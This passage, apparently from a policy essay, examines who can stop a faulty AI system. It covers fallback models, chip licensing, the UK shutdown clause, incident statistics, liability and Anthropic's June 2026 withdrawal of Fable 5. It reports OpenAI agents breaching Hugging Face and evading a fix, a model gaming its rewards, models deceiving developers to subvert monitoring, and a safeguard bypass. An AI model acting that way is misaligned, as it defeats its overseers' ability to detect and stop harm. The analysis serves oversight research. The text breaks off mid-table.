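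Whether switching models does harm depends on where the fault was. If the first model was misreading the invoice layout, the second may read it correctly, which would solve the problem. If the cause was a forged invoice or a mistake in the bank's instructions, the second model receives the same bad material and may well do the same thing. A criminal who wrote the program would choose a second model that would continue, and could keep a downloaded one in reserve.

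The program can distinguish a safety stop from an ordinary outage only if the developer labels its refusal as a safety stop and the bank has written code to handle that label. Developers could agree on a standard error message that means an agent should halt and wait for a person. A careful bank would follow it, but the message couldn't force a careless or hostile deployer to do so.

A government order under the federal bill has the same limit. It would go to the company responsible for one model, so the developer of the second would not be told to refuse the bank. The bill does require the first company to notify operators and users as far as practicable, which would give the bank a chance to turn off the fallback. Perez's warning that a stop at one point "may leave the activity running elsewhere" applies here. But revoking the payment key works whichever model the program calls.

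### Processors that need a licence

Some researchers would put the stop in the chips, below both the developer and the deployer. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes building thousands of small, independent security blocks into each AI processor. Each block generates a random number, and the authorising body signs a licence that matches it. The block checks the signature before letting the processor work. Each licence must match a new random number, so the owner can't reuse an old one. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks to run the chip without a licence.

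The chip stops working when the authorising body stops issuing licences. This applies regardless of who trained the model, whether its weights were downloaded, or whether the agent program has switched to another model, because every model needs processors to run. Licensed chips are therefore the only measure discussed so far that could halt a copy whose owner won't cooperate.

How quickly chip licensing can stop an AI system depends on how long each licence lasts. With weekly licences, a stop could take up to seven days, in which the bank's faulty agent could make 161,280 payments. Hourly licences would cut that to 960, but then an hour's failure at the licensing body could halt every chip that depended on it. The licensing body also can't stop a payment agent without stopping a hospital's scheduling system, because the chip can't detect which one it is running. An isolated site would need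 staff to carry the random numbers out and the licences back in, which makes short licences impractical there.

Petrie's design is for future processors. It uses standard circuit components so that existing factories could build it, but chips already in data centres lack the blocks, and their owners could go on using them for years. Ansari's companion paper on hardware controls rates twenty mechanisms on the same scale as his survey of controls on running models. A control is "near-term" if its technical basis exists and companies need two or three years to integrate it, and "requires R&D" if key parts are missing and it is about five to ten years away. Even if the chips were near-term, they would arrive too late for the systems that banks are deploying now. Governments would also have to agree on who signs the licences, and a country that made its own processors could leave the blocks out.

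### The UK data-centre amendment

In the United Kingdom, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with the support of eleven other MPs from several parties. The clause would allow regulations letting a government minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in it (UK Parliament, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026).

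The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The clause's examples of such a risk are severe, large-scale harm to human life and large-scale disruption of essential services. An error that made two hundred banks pay their suppliers twice would probably not meet this threshold.

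Under the British clause, the shutdown capability would belong to the data centre's operator, which may be neither the developer nor the deployer. Regulations would have to set requirements for the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, a secure channel for receiving it and regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. The clause covers exercises and restarting more fully than the AI Kill Switch Act does.

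The emergency power could also cover a downloaded model, because it applies to AI systems regardless of who trained them. But an operator that rents out machines may not know which customer is running which model. Unless it kept a register, it might have to turn off a whole hall of machines to stop one system. The definition of an AI system also covers only those available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A criminal's private copy attacking the power grid from a rented server in London is available to neither group, so on a plain reading the emergency power would not apply to it.

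The main limit is geography, because a data centre in Virginia can answer requests from Britain and a British order to British data centres wouldn't affect it. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, warns that a domestic order may affect one part of a system while the model or its backup is in another country.

The government gave a similar reason for rejecting the idea in September 2026. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere," as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) also quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off." This is a good argument against relying on the power to contain dangerous AI worldwide, but it is weaker against the narrower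 use that Sobel's clause describes, which is turning off a system in a British data centre that is damaging British networks.

The Commons debated the clause in June, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that he called the powers a "vital safety net." Neither version is likely to become law without government support.

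The government's own amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would instead let ministers order certain organisations, including providers of essential services, to stop using a supplier's product or to disable it, where its use threatens national security. The order goes to the organisation using the product, so the supplier could be anywhere in the world. If a power company relied on a model hosted in Virginia, a minister could tell the company to disconnect it. In effect, the deployer would stop the system on government orders, which depends on the company being able to work without the model. The process isn't designed to be fast, because ministers would normally have to consult both the user and the supplier first, though they could skip this step where national security requires it.

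### Computing without a centre

Shutting down a data centre stops a model only if the model depends on it. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways computing is spreading out. In distributed computing, one company links machines at several sites, as OpenAI did to train GPT-4.5. The company still coordinates the work and can stop it, although an order to a single site might not be enough. In decentralised computing, many people contribute machines over the internet and no central body coordinates them.

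The technical obstacle has been communication, because machines that train a model together have to keep comparing results, which used to require very fast connections inside one building. Newer methods cut this traffic by a factor of up to 500. Contributors on different continents trained a model called INTELLECT-1 while synchronising their work only once every 38 minutes. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the machines would also check each other's work and share out tasks among themselves. If one failed, the others would reorganise and continue, and they would do the same if a government closed a data centre in the network.

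Developers are working on decentralised methods for running finished models as well as training them, and running matters more for an emergency stop. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that no training network was fully decentralised, and that models trained on these networks had about ten billion parameters and performed worse than others of their size. People in the field had already named the "no off-switch" problem but had no clear solution to it.

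Decentralisation would weaken chip licensing less than it would weaken orders to data centres, because the licence applies to each processor wherever it is. But licensing fails when contributors use processors without the security blocks, and a volunteer network could draw on millions of older gaming cards that lack them. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to study proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. AI work makes different demands on processors, so that number doesn't translate directly into the size of model such a network could run. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead, partly because the fast memory in the best AI processors is too expensive for most volunteers. If they are right, the most capable models will mostly remain in large data centres, where a host can still turn them off.

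## Who notices the danger, and who acts on it

The ability to stop every copy of an AI system is useful only if someone notices the danger and decides to act. The largest study of how often that happens is Perez's analysis of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI systems. It shows that when a system was stopped, an institution usually stopped it.

### What stopped 241 harmful systems

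Perez used the May 2026 version of the database, which had 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models read the database's summary and up to eight reports. They first classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, which excluded 187 and left 1,213. They then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

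In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The table shows what stopped the other 241.

| Kind of stop | Incidents | Share of stops | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private withdrawal or suspension | 76 | 32% | A company, whether developer or deployer |
| Administrative order | 58 | 24% | A regulator or other government body |
| Court order | 41 | 17% | A judge |
| Infrastructure cut-off | 34 | 14% | A platform or cloud host |
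| Built-in technical stop | 32 | 13% | A mechanism inside the system |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. In 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, and in 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The count groups shutdowns by who or what made the decision, and automatic cut-offs, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, were the rarest kind. The technical means still matter, because Microsoft could withdraw Tay only by using controls it already had.

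Perez does not show whether developers or deployers stop more systems. The private withdrawals include stops by both, and although the coding form had a field for who triggered each stop, Perez doesn't report the split. His examples don't answer the question either. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but Uber, like Microsoft, had developed the system it was running.

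The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count. An incident in which a shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one hitting a small child is therefore listed as having no stop. Yet Uber's suspension counts as a stop, even though it also followed a completed harm.

### Missing authority, missing technology and unused stops

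The models classified no incident as impossible to stop, even in principle. Of the 972 unstopped incidents, 340 had a stop available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Perez recorded legal or institutional authority as missing in 506 of these cases and technology in 126.

"Missing authority" includes even cases in which a company could have switched off its own system but nobody could make it do so. Perez's main example is COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions while researchers documented its errors and racial skew. A court could have stopped consulting the scores at any time, but no institution had the job of reviewing the program and suspending it.

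The balance reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Among these systems, authority was missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. Those 30 included 15 vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents of the kind a bank might use.

In the same data, someone or something stopped 38 of the 120 incidents involving agentic systems (32%), compared with 18% for simpler tools. Of the 82 agentic incidents that were not stopped, 35 had a missing element, and in the other 47 a stop was available but nobody used it. A duty to build a stop would therefore have changed nothing in more than half of the unstopped agentic incidents unless it also got someone to use it. The true number may be lower than 47, because the coding rules placed many doubtful cases in the "available" group.

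Many of the cases coded as lacking authority don't involve a runaway agent. Under one coding rule, deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms counted as lacking authority, on the ground that the victims mainly needed a legal right to have the material removed. Claude's explanations cite this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Taking down a fake video is very different from halting a program that pays invoices, and a reader who thought the main obstacle was that content is hard to screen would count many of these cases as technical.

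The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what had stopped the system in 80%, and on feasibility in only 60%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This measure tends to understate agreement when most cases fall in one category, as they do here. Perez settled some disagreements himself and the rest by rules fixed beforehand, which resolved close calls in favour of a stop. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the unstopped share to about 86%. He also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

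Reporting bias is a bigger problem. A bank that revokes a faulty agent's key before any money leaves has no harm to report, and nobody is likely to write about it. The database includes near harms but doesn't label all of them, so nobody can tell how many successful stops it misses. The 80% covers publicised harms and isn't the failure rate of emergency stops in general.

### Patterns and effects

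A developer can notice a fault that is too rare for any one customer to recognise. Suppose a new version of the model makes the banks' agents pay one invoice in every 10,000 twice. An agent that pays four invoices a minute will make one duplicate payment about every 42 hours, and a clerk may blame the supplier. The developer serves 120 of the 200 banks from its own servers, and their agents would together make about 69 duplicate payments a day. If the duplicates all began on the evening of an update, the cause would be fairly obvious.

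But the developer would notice only if it compared payment requests for repeated invoice numbers, and even then it couldn't be sure what a repetition meant. The first payment might have failed, or the bank might be paying in instalments. The bank's ledger would show what happened, but the developer can't see it. The developer also can't see requests from the eighty banks that reach the model through another company's cloud or run their own copies.

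The bank sees less of the pattern but more of the effects. Its accounts stop balancing, a supplier calls to return money, and a payment run that normally costs $480,000 an hour costs more. Perez observes that banks, hospitals and airlines encounter AI failures before the model's provider does, but depend on that provider more than earlier industries depended on their suppliers. An airline doesn't build its aircraft, but it employs engineers and monitors flight data, so it can use its own evidence to challenge the manufacturer. It must also report certain occurrences, which an investigator independent of both companies can examine. A company that deploys a model has no comparable independent investigator.

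Perez would strengthen the deployer's position with three changes to European law. Deployers would get access to the provider's records of how it tested the system. They would report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities at the same time, instead of telling the provider first, as they do now. And if a deployer presented credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. The last change matters most for a shared fault, because a bank can now use its evidence to stop its own agent, but that evidence has no guaranteed effect on the same model anywhere else.

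Other people may notice before either company does. A supplier who is paid twice knows something is wrong, and the relatives of someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide may know too. The law gives these people little influence. Under the EU AI Act, anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. In the United States, twelve states now require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have stopped the chatbot from replying after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator working for the operator had reviewed the exchange.

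### Who found OpenAI's agents

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company knew about the damage, but the developer of the AI model responsible had the records that could explain it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion. The company closed the route into its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked stolen credentials. It then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. When it published its account on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible.

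On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source of the activity and confirmed that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it. OpenAI said its own security team had also found anomalous activity. But an anomaly in one company's logs does not show that another company has been breached. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials exposed during OpenAI's investigation.

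Reports of the delay differ partly because they measure different intervals. Perez counts four days from when Hugging Face stopped the intrusion to when OpenAI traced it. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, relays a Reuters report that the agents had been active for more than a week before OpenAI realised, by which time someone had already alerted the FBI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives the longest figure, counting from the weekend of the attack to the day OpenAI told Hugging Face. On any of these counts, a developer duty that began when OpenAI knew its agents were responsible would have begun after the emergency was over.

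An outage on 4 July led OpenAI to discover that its agents had compromised an internal software repository. It believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training, but the agents soon found another way to communicate. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded in its technical report that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. The company had seen a warning but misjudged how serious it was, and better monitoring alone would not have prevented that mistake.

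The agents were in an internal test for which OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual deployment safeguards. A developer may watch its commercial service more closely. Still, OpenAI was running the agents itself, and few companies have more expertise in AI or more access to the relevant records. A developer whose model runs inside a bank's program has much less information.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. A deployer that relies on one developer for both its agent and its investigation could be unable to use the model to investigate when the agent goes wrong. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure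 before an incident.

### The cost of acting on an alarm

A company that notices a danger may not have a financial reason to act on it. A company that considered only its own finances would stop a system when p × s × H is greater than C. Here p is the chance that the danger is real, s is the share of the harm the company would have to pay for, H is the harm a stop would prevent, and C is what the stop would cost the company.

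Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a fault will cost its customers $10 million overnight, and that halting the model would lose it $500,000 in revenue. The expected harm is $2 million. If its contracts make it liable for a tenth of that, its own expected loss is $200,000, so it leaves the model running. It would gain by halting the model only if it had to pay for more than a quarter of the harm. Halting a model with more customers loses more revenue, so the incentive to wait is strongest for the models whose faults would affect the most customers.

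Perez similarly points out that the company best placed to evaluate a model has legal, financial and reputational reasons to keep it running. But concern for its reputation can also lead a company to withdraw a model. Private withdrawals were the most common kind of stop in his study, and Microsoft withdrew Tay without a court order. Anthropic rolled back the training of one model in February 2026 after finding that it had learned to game its rewards. In August OpenAI paused any internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security controls, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's most serious category of cyber capability. These two decisions delayed the developers' own work but did not interrupt a service that customers were paying for that day, so they are modest evidence of what a developer would do if two hundred banks were connected to its model.

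A deployer's incentive to halt a system depends on how much of the harm it would bear itself. The bank loses its own money when its agent pays twice, so s is close to one and even a weak alarm justifies a halt. If the same bank used an agent to reject loan applications, most of the harm from an error would fall on the applicants. When courts used COMPAS, defendants served the extra jail time that its errors caused. Australia's automated "robodebt" system sent people demands for money they did not owe, so its errors could bring the government revenue. Letting deployers decide when to shut a system down works best when they would bear most of the harm.

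The employee who has to act may also weigh the risks differently from the company. An engineer who halts supplier payments overnight on a false alarm will have to explain it in the morning, but if the engineer waits and the alarm was real, several people will share the blame. A company can reduce the pressure to wait by deciding in advance which signs justify a stop and promising not to punish anyone who acts on them.

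### Companies that judge their own triggers

Laws that require a company to stop an AI system usually let the company decide whether the condition for stopping has been met. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer must suspend a system when it has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk. Perez points out that the provider writes those instructions, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find the risks that remain when it follows them. A bank, for example, could decide in good faith that a few duplicate payments were normal. Only two of the risk triggers in his survey, one Korean and one Vietnamese, do not depend on the regulated company's judgement.

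California and New York define the danger signs more precisely in their laws on frontier models, the most powerful ones. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to subvert monitoring. They have 15 days to report in California and, from January 2027, will have 72 hours in New York. Both deadlines shorten to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law specifies what the agency that receives the report should do with it.

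Developers' own safety policies have another weakness. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be good at hiding evidence. The policy therefore requires very high standards of evidence. Perez considers this a poor response because a system that can hide evidence could make a bad assessment appear to meet the standard.

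Outside checks would help, and several partly exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading developers, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily committed to this. The EU has a scientific panel that can alert regulators to a risk from a general-purpose model but can't compel the developer to give it access. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. These measures all help people outside the company learn about a danger, but none gives the person who knows about it the power to stop the system.

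### People who stop watching

Companies often respond to these worries by putting a person in charge of the agent, but that person has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong. If a clerk must approve the payment agent's four payments a minute and one in a thousand is wrong, the clerk has fifteen seconds for each invoice and will see a bad one about every four hours. By then the clerk has approved nearly a thousand good ones and has good reason to expect the next to be good too.

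When one of Uber's self-driving cars was in a fatal crash in 2018, a trained safety operator was in the driving seat and could have used the brake, as her job required. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip and failed to monitor the road. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent as the automation performed well.

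The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But awareness helps little when the clerk has only fifteen seconds for each decision. The bank would do better to have the payment system hold unusual payments, such as any second payment on the same invoice, and send the clerk only those. If that left ten an hour, the clerk would have six minutes for each and would expect to find errors among them.

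Developers also have overseers, who watch far more activity. A developer that receives millions of requests an hour needs automatic monitors to choose what its staff see. If the monitors flag one harmless request in 10,000, a million requests produce a hundred false alarms, and the staff will learn to expect the next alarm to be false. Hugging Face had used AI to filter its alerts before the break-in, which spread through its systems over a weekend. Afterwards it changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

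### What liability changes

Liability raises s, the share of the harm that a company has to pay for. In the example above, a developer responsible for half its customers' losses would expect to lose $1 million by leaving the model running, twice the cost of halting it. It would also have a reason to improve its monitoring, since halting the model earlier would reduce the losses it has to compensate.

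The European Union is about to move some liability towards developers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so the developer of a model could be liable for damage caused by a vendor's agent that uses it. If both are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from either, and neither can exclude its liability to the claimant by contract.

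Under the older rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The new directive limits this defence while the manufacturer still controls the product. A manufacturer has control as long as it makes or authorises changes to the product, or can supply updates itself or through another company. During that time, it can be liable for a defect caused by its software, an update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

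A developer that serves a model from its own computers would struggle to deny having this control, because it can replace the model overnight. If an update introduces a dangerous fault, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the version it first released was sound. The directive doesn't create a separate duty to switch a product off, but the longer a faulty model runs, the more claims the developer may face. Downloaded weights are harder to classify, since the developer can publish a corrected version but can't install it on anyone else's machine. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The developers most able to halt their models therefore face the most pressure under this test.

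Deployers face less consistent pressure. A hospital that only uses a vendor's system is generally not its manufacturer, so a patient would have to sue the hospital under national law, which often requires proof of fault. A company that develops an AI system for its own use counts as a manufacturer. So does one that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available or puts it into service. A bank that wrote its own agent could share liability with the model's developer if the agent injured someone.

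The developer would owe nothing under the directive for duplicate payments, because the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. It doesn't cover the financial losses of a bank or its suppliers. For most office agents, how much of the harm the developer must pay for will still depend on its contracts and on national law.

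Liability could also discourage a stop, if a company fears that halting its product will look like an admission. Courts may consider a recall or similar safety measure when they decide whether a product was defective, although the directive's recitals say that they should not presume a defect from such a measure alone. A company's lawyers may still worry, particularly if the halt comes before anyone has found the cause. But courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case, and they must presume a defect if it refuses. The company would then find it hard to keep records of an alarm it ignored out of the case.

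In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose using a limit on liability to persuade deployers to accept a stop that someone else controls. The people an agent affects would decide at regular intervals whether it may keep running. Each person spends units of a special currency for or against the agent. The system takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots on each side and squares each total, so many small contributions count for more than one large one. Five supporters who spend four units each produce a score of 100, while one opponent who spends 36 units produces a score of 36. If the supporters' score is high enough and exceeds the opponents' by a set margin, the agent receives a licence for a limited amount of computing.

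Chandra and colleagues accept that a commercial platform may not want to let outsiders halt its agent and trigger claims against the platform. In return, their scheme would cap the liability of a deployer that stayed within the authorised limits. The cap would weaken the deployer's own reason to stop early, so the scheme depends on the voters noticing the harm. A capable agent might manipulate those voters, which Chandra and colleagues regard as the central unsolved problem. They confine the scheme to reversible harms and would leave catastrophic risks to a safety limit that no vote could override.

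## What a stop costs and who bears it

When a developer stops a model, customers who were using it without trouble lose it too. A developer's stop can affect far more bystanders than a deployer's, which matters in deciding who should be able to shut a system down. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer because the US government had barred some customers from using them.

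### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night about a way round the safeguards, and that at least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company, but the models stayed up.

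Anthropic received a written export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The government has not made the order's legal basis public. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone but left its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologised to customers and objected that a narrow potential bypass was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people."

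The cut-off took several hours. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Simon Willison (2026) published the log of a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. The script received responses until 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order. Anthropic had posted a notice that it had suspended access at 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), so at least one customer could still use the model more than an hour later. Talks with officials may explain part of the delay. For customers who used the models through AWS, the cut-off also depended on AWS. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

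Access came back in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft only that access would follow "as quickly as possible." Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

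Customers continued to bear part of the burden of the stop after it ended. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that in more than 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon reported, but the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It sends whatever it blocks to Opus 4.8, an older model.

The benefit of the withdrawal is unclear. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from a Chinese developer, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 identifying. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government disclosed no specific finding to counter it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and fixed or paused the model itself.

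### What customers lost and what they switched to

Some customers lost work in progress. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated jobs frozen partway through, and that companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with rival models, some of them cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic had offered subscribers to several paid plans use of the model at no extra charge until 22 June, and they lost ten days of that offer. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. These refunds don't cover the cost of abandoned jobs.

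Security teams at companies with early access to Mythos 5 lost a tool they had been using to search their own software for flaws and test their defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the halt left less time to build defences before attackers make full use of such models. Two days after the order, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to the administration asking it to lift the ban. If they were right about the model's value, the halt also harmed people who were not Anthropic's customers but relied on software that its customers were repairing.

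The best figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) counted the text that users sent through it each week. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. The share of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. The zero looks too low, since the same analysis records about 63 billion tokens a day for an older GLM model in early June, nearly 2% of the traffic. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which suppliers measure use.)

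The daily token counts don't fit a rush from Anthropic to GLM after the stop, though some press coverage suggested one at the time. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described the suspension as an opening for the Chinese company and a source of doubt about the reliability of American AI. But on Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM traffic was 50 billion tokens, below its usual level. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at a tenth of Fable 5's price. Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% between the second and fourth weeks of June, so most of its users on OpenRouter probably moved to its other models or had never left them.

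Customers were already leaving because of price. American models' share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from about 70% in mid-2025 to about 30% a year later, according to Fortune (2026), a decline much too large for one nineteen-day outage to explain. Businesses did not return in large numbers either. Wright (2026), in *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic's Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*, reports August data from 70,000 businesses in which Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of their spending with Anthropic, mainly because they found it too expensive.

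The direct damage seems to have been modest. The research firm Forrester thought companies had not had time to build Fable 5 deeply into their systems in the three days it was available, and Gartner, another research firm, also judged the immediate impact limited. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer abruptly withdrew a model that thousands of companies had used every day for two years.

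### Why a sudden halt can do harm

Perez gives the example of an escalator, whose stop button works at once, so someone who presses it without good reason can injure the people riding. An AI system can likewise be dangerous to stop, even if it is safe both while running and once stopped.

In one early use of Fable 5, the payments company Stripe overhauled 50 million lines of software in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months. If the model had been shut down at noon, half the files might have followed the new design and half the old one, and the software might not have run at all. Engineers could have gone back to the morning's version if they had kept a copy, but finishing the job by hand would have taken weeks. Stopping such a job safely requires a saved copy of the software and a tested way to restore it, and both have to exist before the model starts.

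Physical systems are harder because they keep changing after the agent stops. Suppose an agent sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks every few minutes. If the developer cuts off the model, the pump can hold its last setting, which may be safe for an hour but will be wrong by morning, when demand has risen. The waterworks needs a simple controller that can keep the dose within limits, an alarm that sounds when the agent stops, and an operator who knows how to take over. It also needs to know how long the held setting stays safe, because that determines how quickly the operator must arrive.

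The developer can provide none of this. It can stop the model from answering, but the program at the waterworks determines what the pump does next. The developer could give customers time, either by refusing new tasks while letting the model finish those under way or by warning customers half an hour before cutting them off. How much time to give depends on the fault. If a model is making duplicate payments, a half-hour delay lets hundreds more through. If a few skilled users have learned to evade a filter, the same delay adds little risk and lets thousands of other customers save their work. The June directive took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to give such a warning.

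### Critical infrastructure in the two bills

The two main American bills on developer shutdown both address the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power and water, but they make different people responsible for weighing it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the developer to take the risk into account "as appropriate." A developer would seldom know enough about its customers' operations to do this well.

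The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to consider the risk of disruption when it writes the rules on shutdown capability, and the department at least has contacts across the affected industries. The bill's section on emergency orders doesn't repeat that requirement. An order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, with no mention of what else depends on the model. An official could read proportionality to include the damage a halt would do, but the bill doesn't require that reading. The company must notify operators and users, though the notice doesn't have to reach them before the model stops.

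The bill's most useful idea for a hospital or power company is to move dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. If the department adopted this optional measure, the rule would bind the developer, which can keep an earlier version running but can't install a backup controller at a waterworks. Requiring a backup controller would take a duty on the deployer, like the one in the first draft of Montana's law. A combined rule could also require infrastructure companies to tell the developer in advance which accounts control physical equipment, how long that equipment can run safely without the model, and whom to call, so that the developer could weigh this information before a stop.

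### A worked comparison

The cost of a stop depends heavily on how many firms share the fault. In an invented example, a model has 10,000 customers, and a fault costs each affected firm 1,000 euros a minute. A deployer with a working stop halts its own system in 15 minutes. The developer needs 125 minutes, because it must first learn of the fault and confirm it. Stopping the model for everyone costs each customer 1,200 euros in lost work, or 12 million euros in total.

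If the fault affects one firm, perhaps because of a mistake in its own instructions, the firm can limit the loss to 15,000 euros by stopping its own system. If it has to wait for the developer to stop the whole model, it loses 125,000 euros and the customers together lose another 12 million.

Now suppose the fault affects all 10,000 firms and would run for a day if nobody stopped it, and that 4,000 of the firms have no working stop. With deployer stops alone, 6,000 firms lose 15,000 euros each, or 90 million in total, and the other 4,000 lose 1.44 million each, or 5.76 billion in total. With only the developer's stop, every firm loses 125,000 euros, or 1.25 billion in total. With both, the 6,000 firms still lose 90 million, but the developer's stop limits the other 4,000 firms' total loss to 500 million.

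| Who can stop | One firm affected | All 10,000 affected, before outage costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers only | €15,000 | €5.85 billion |
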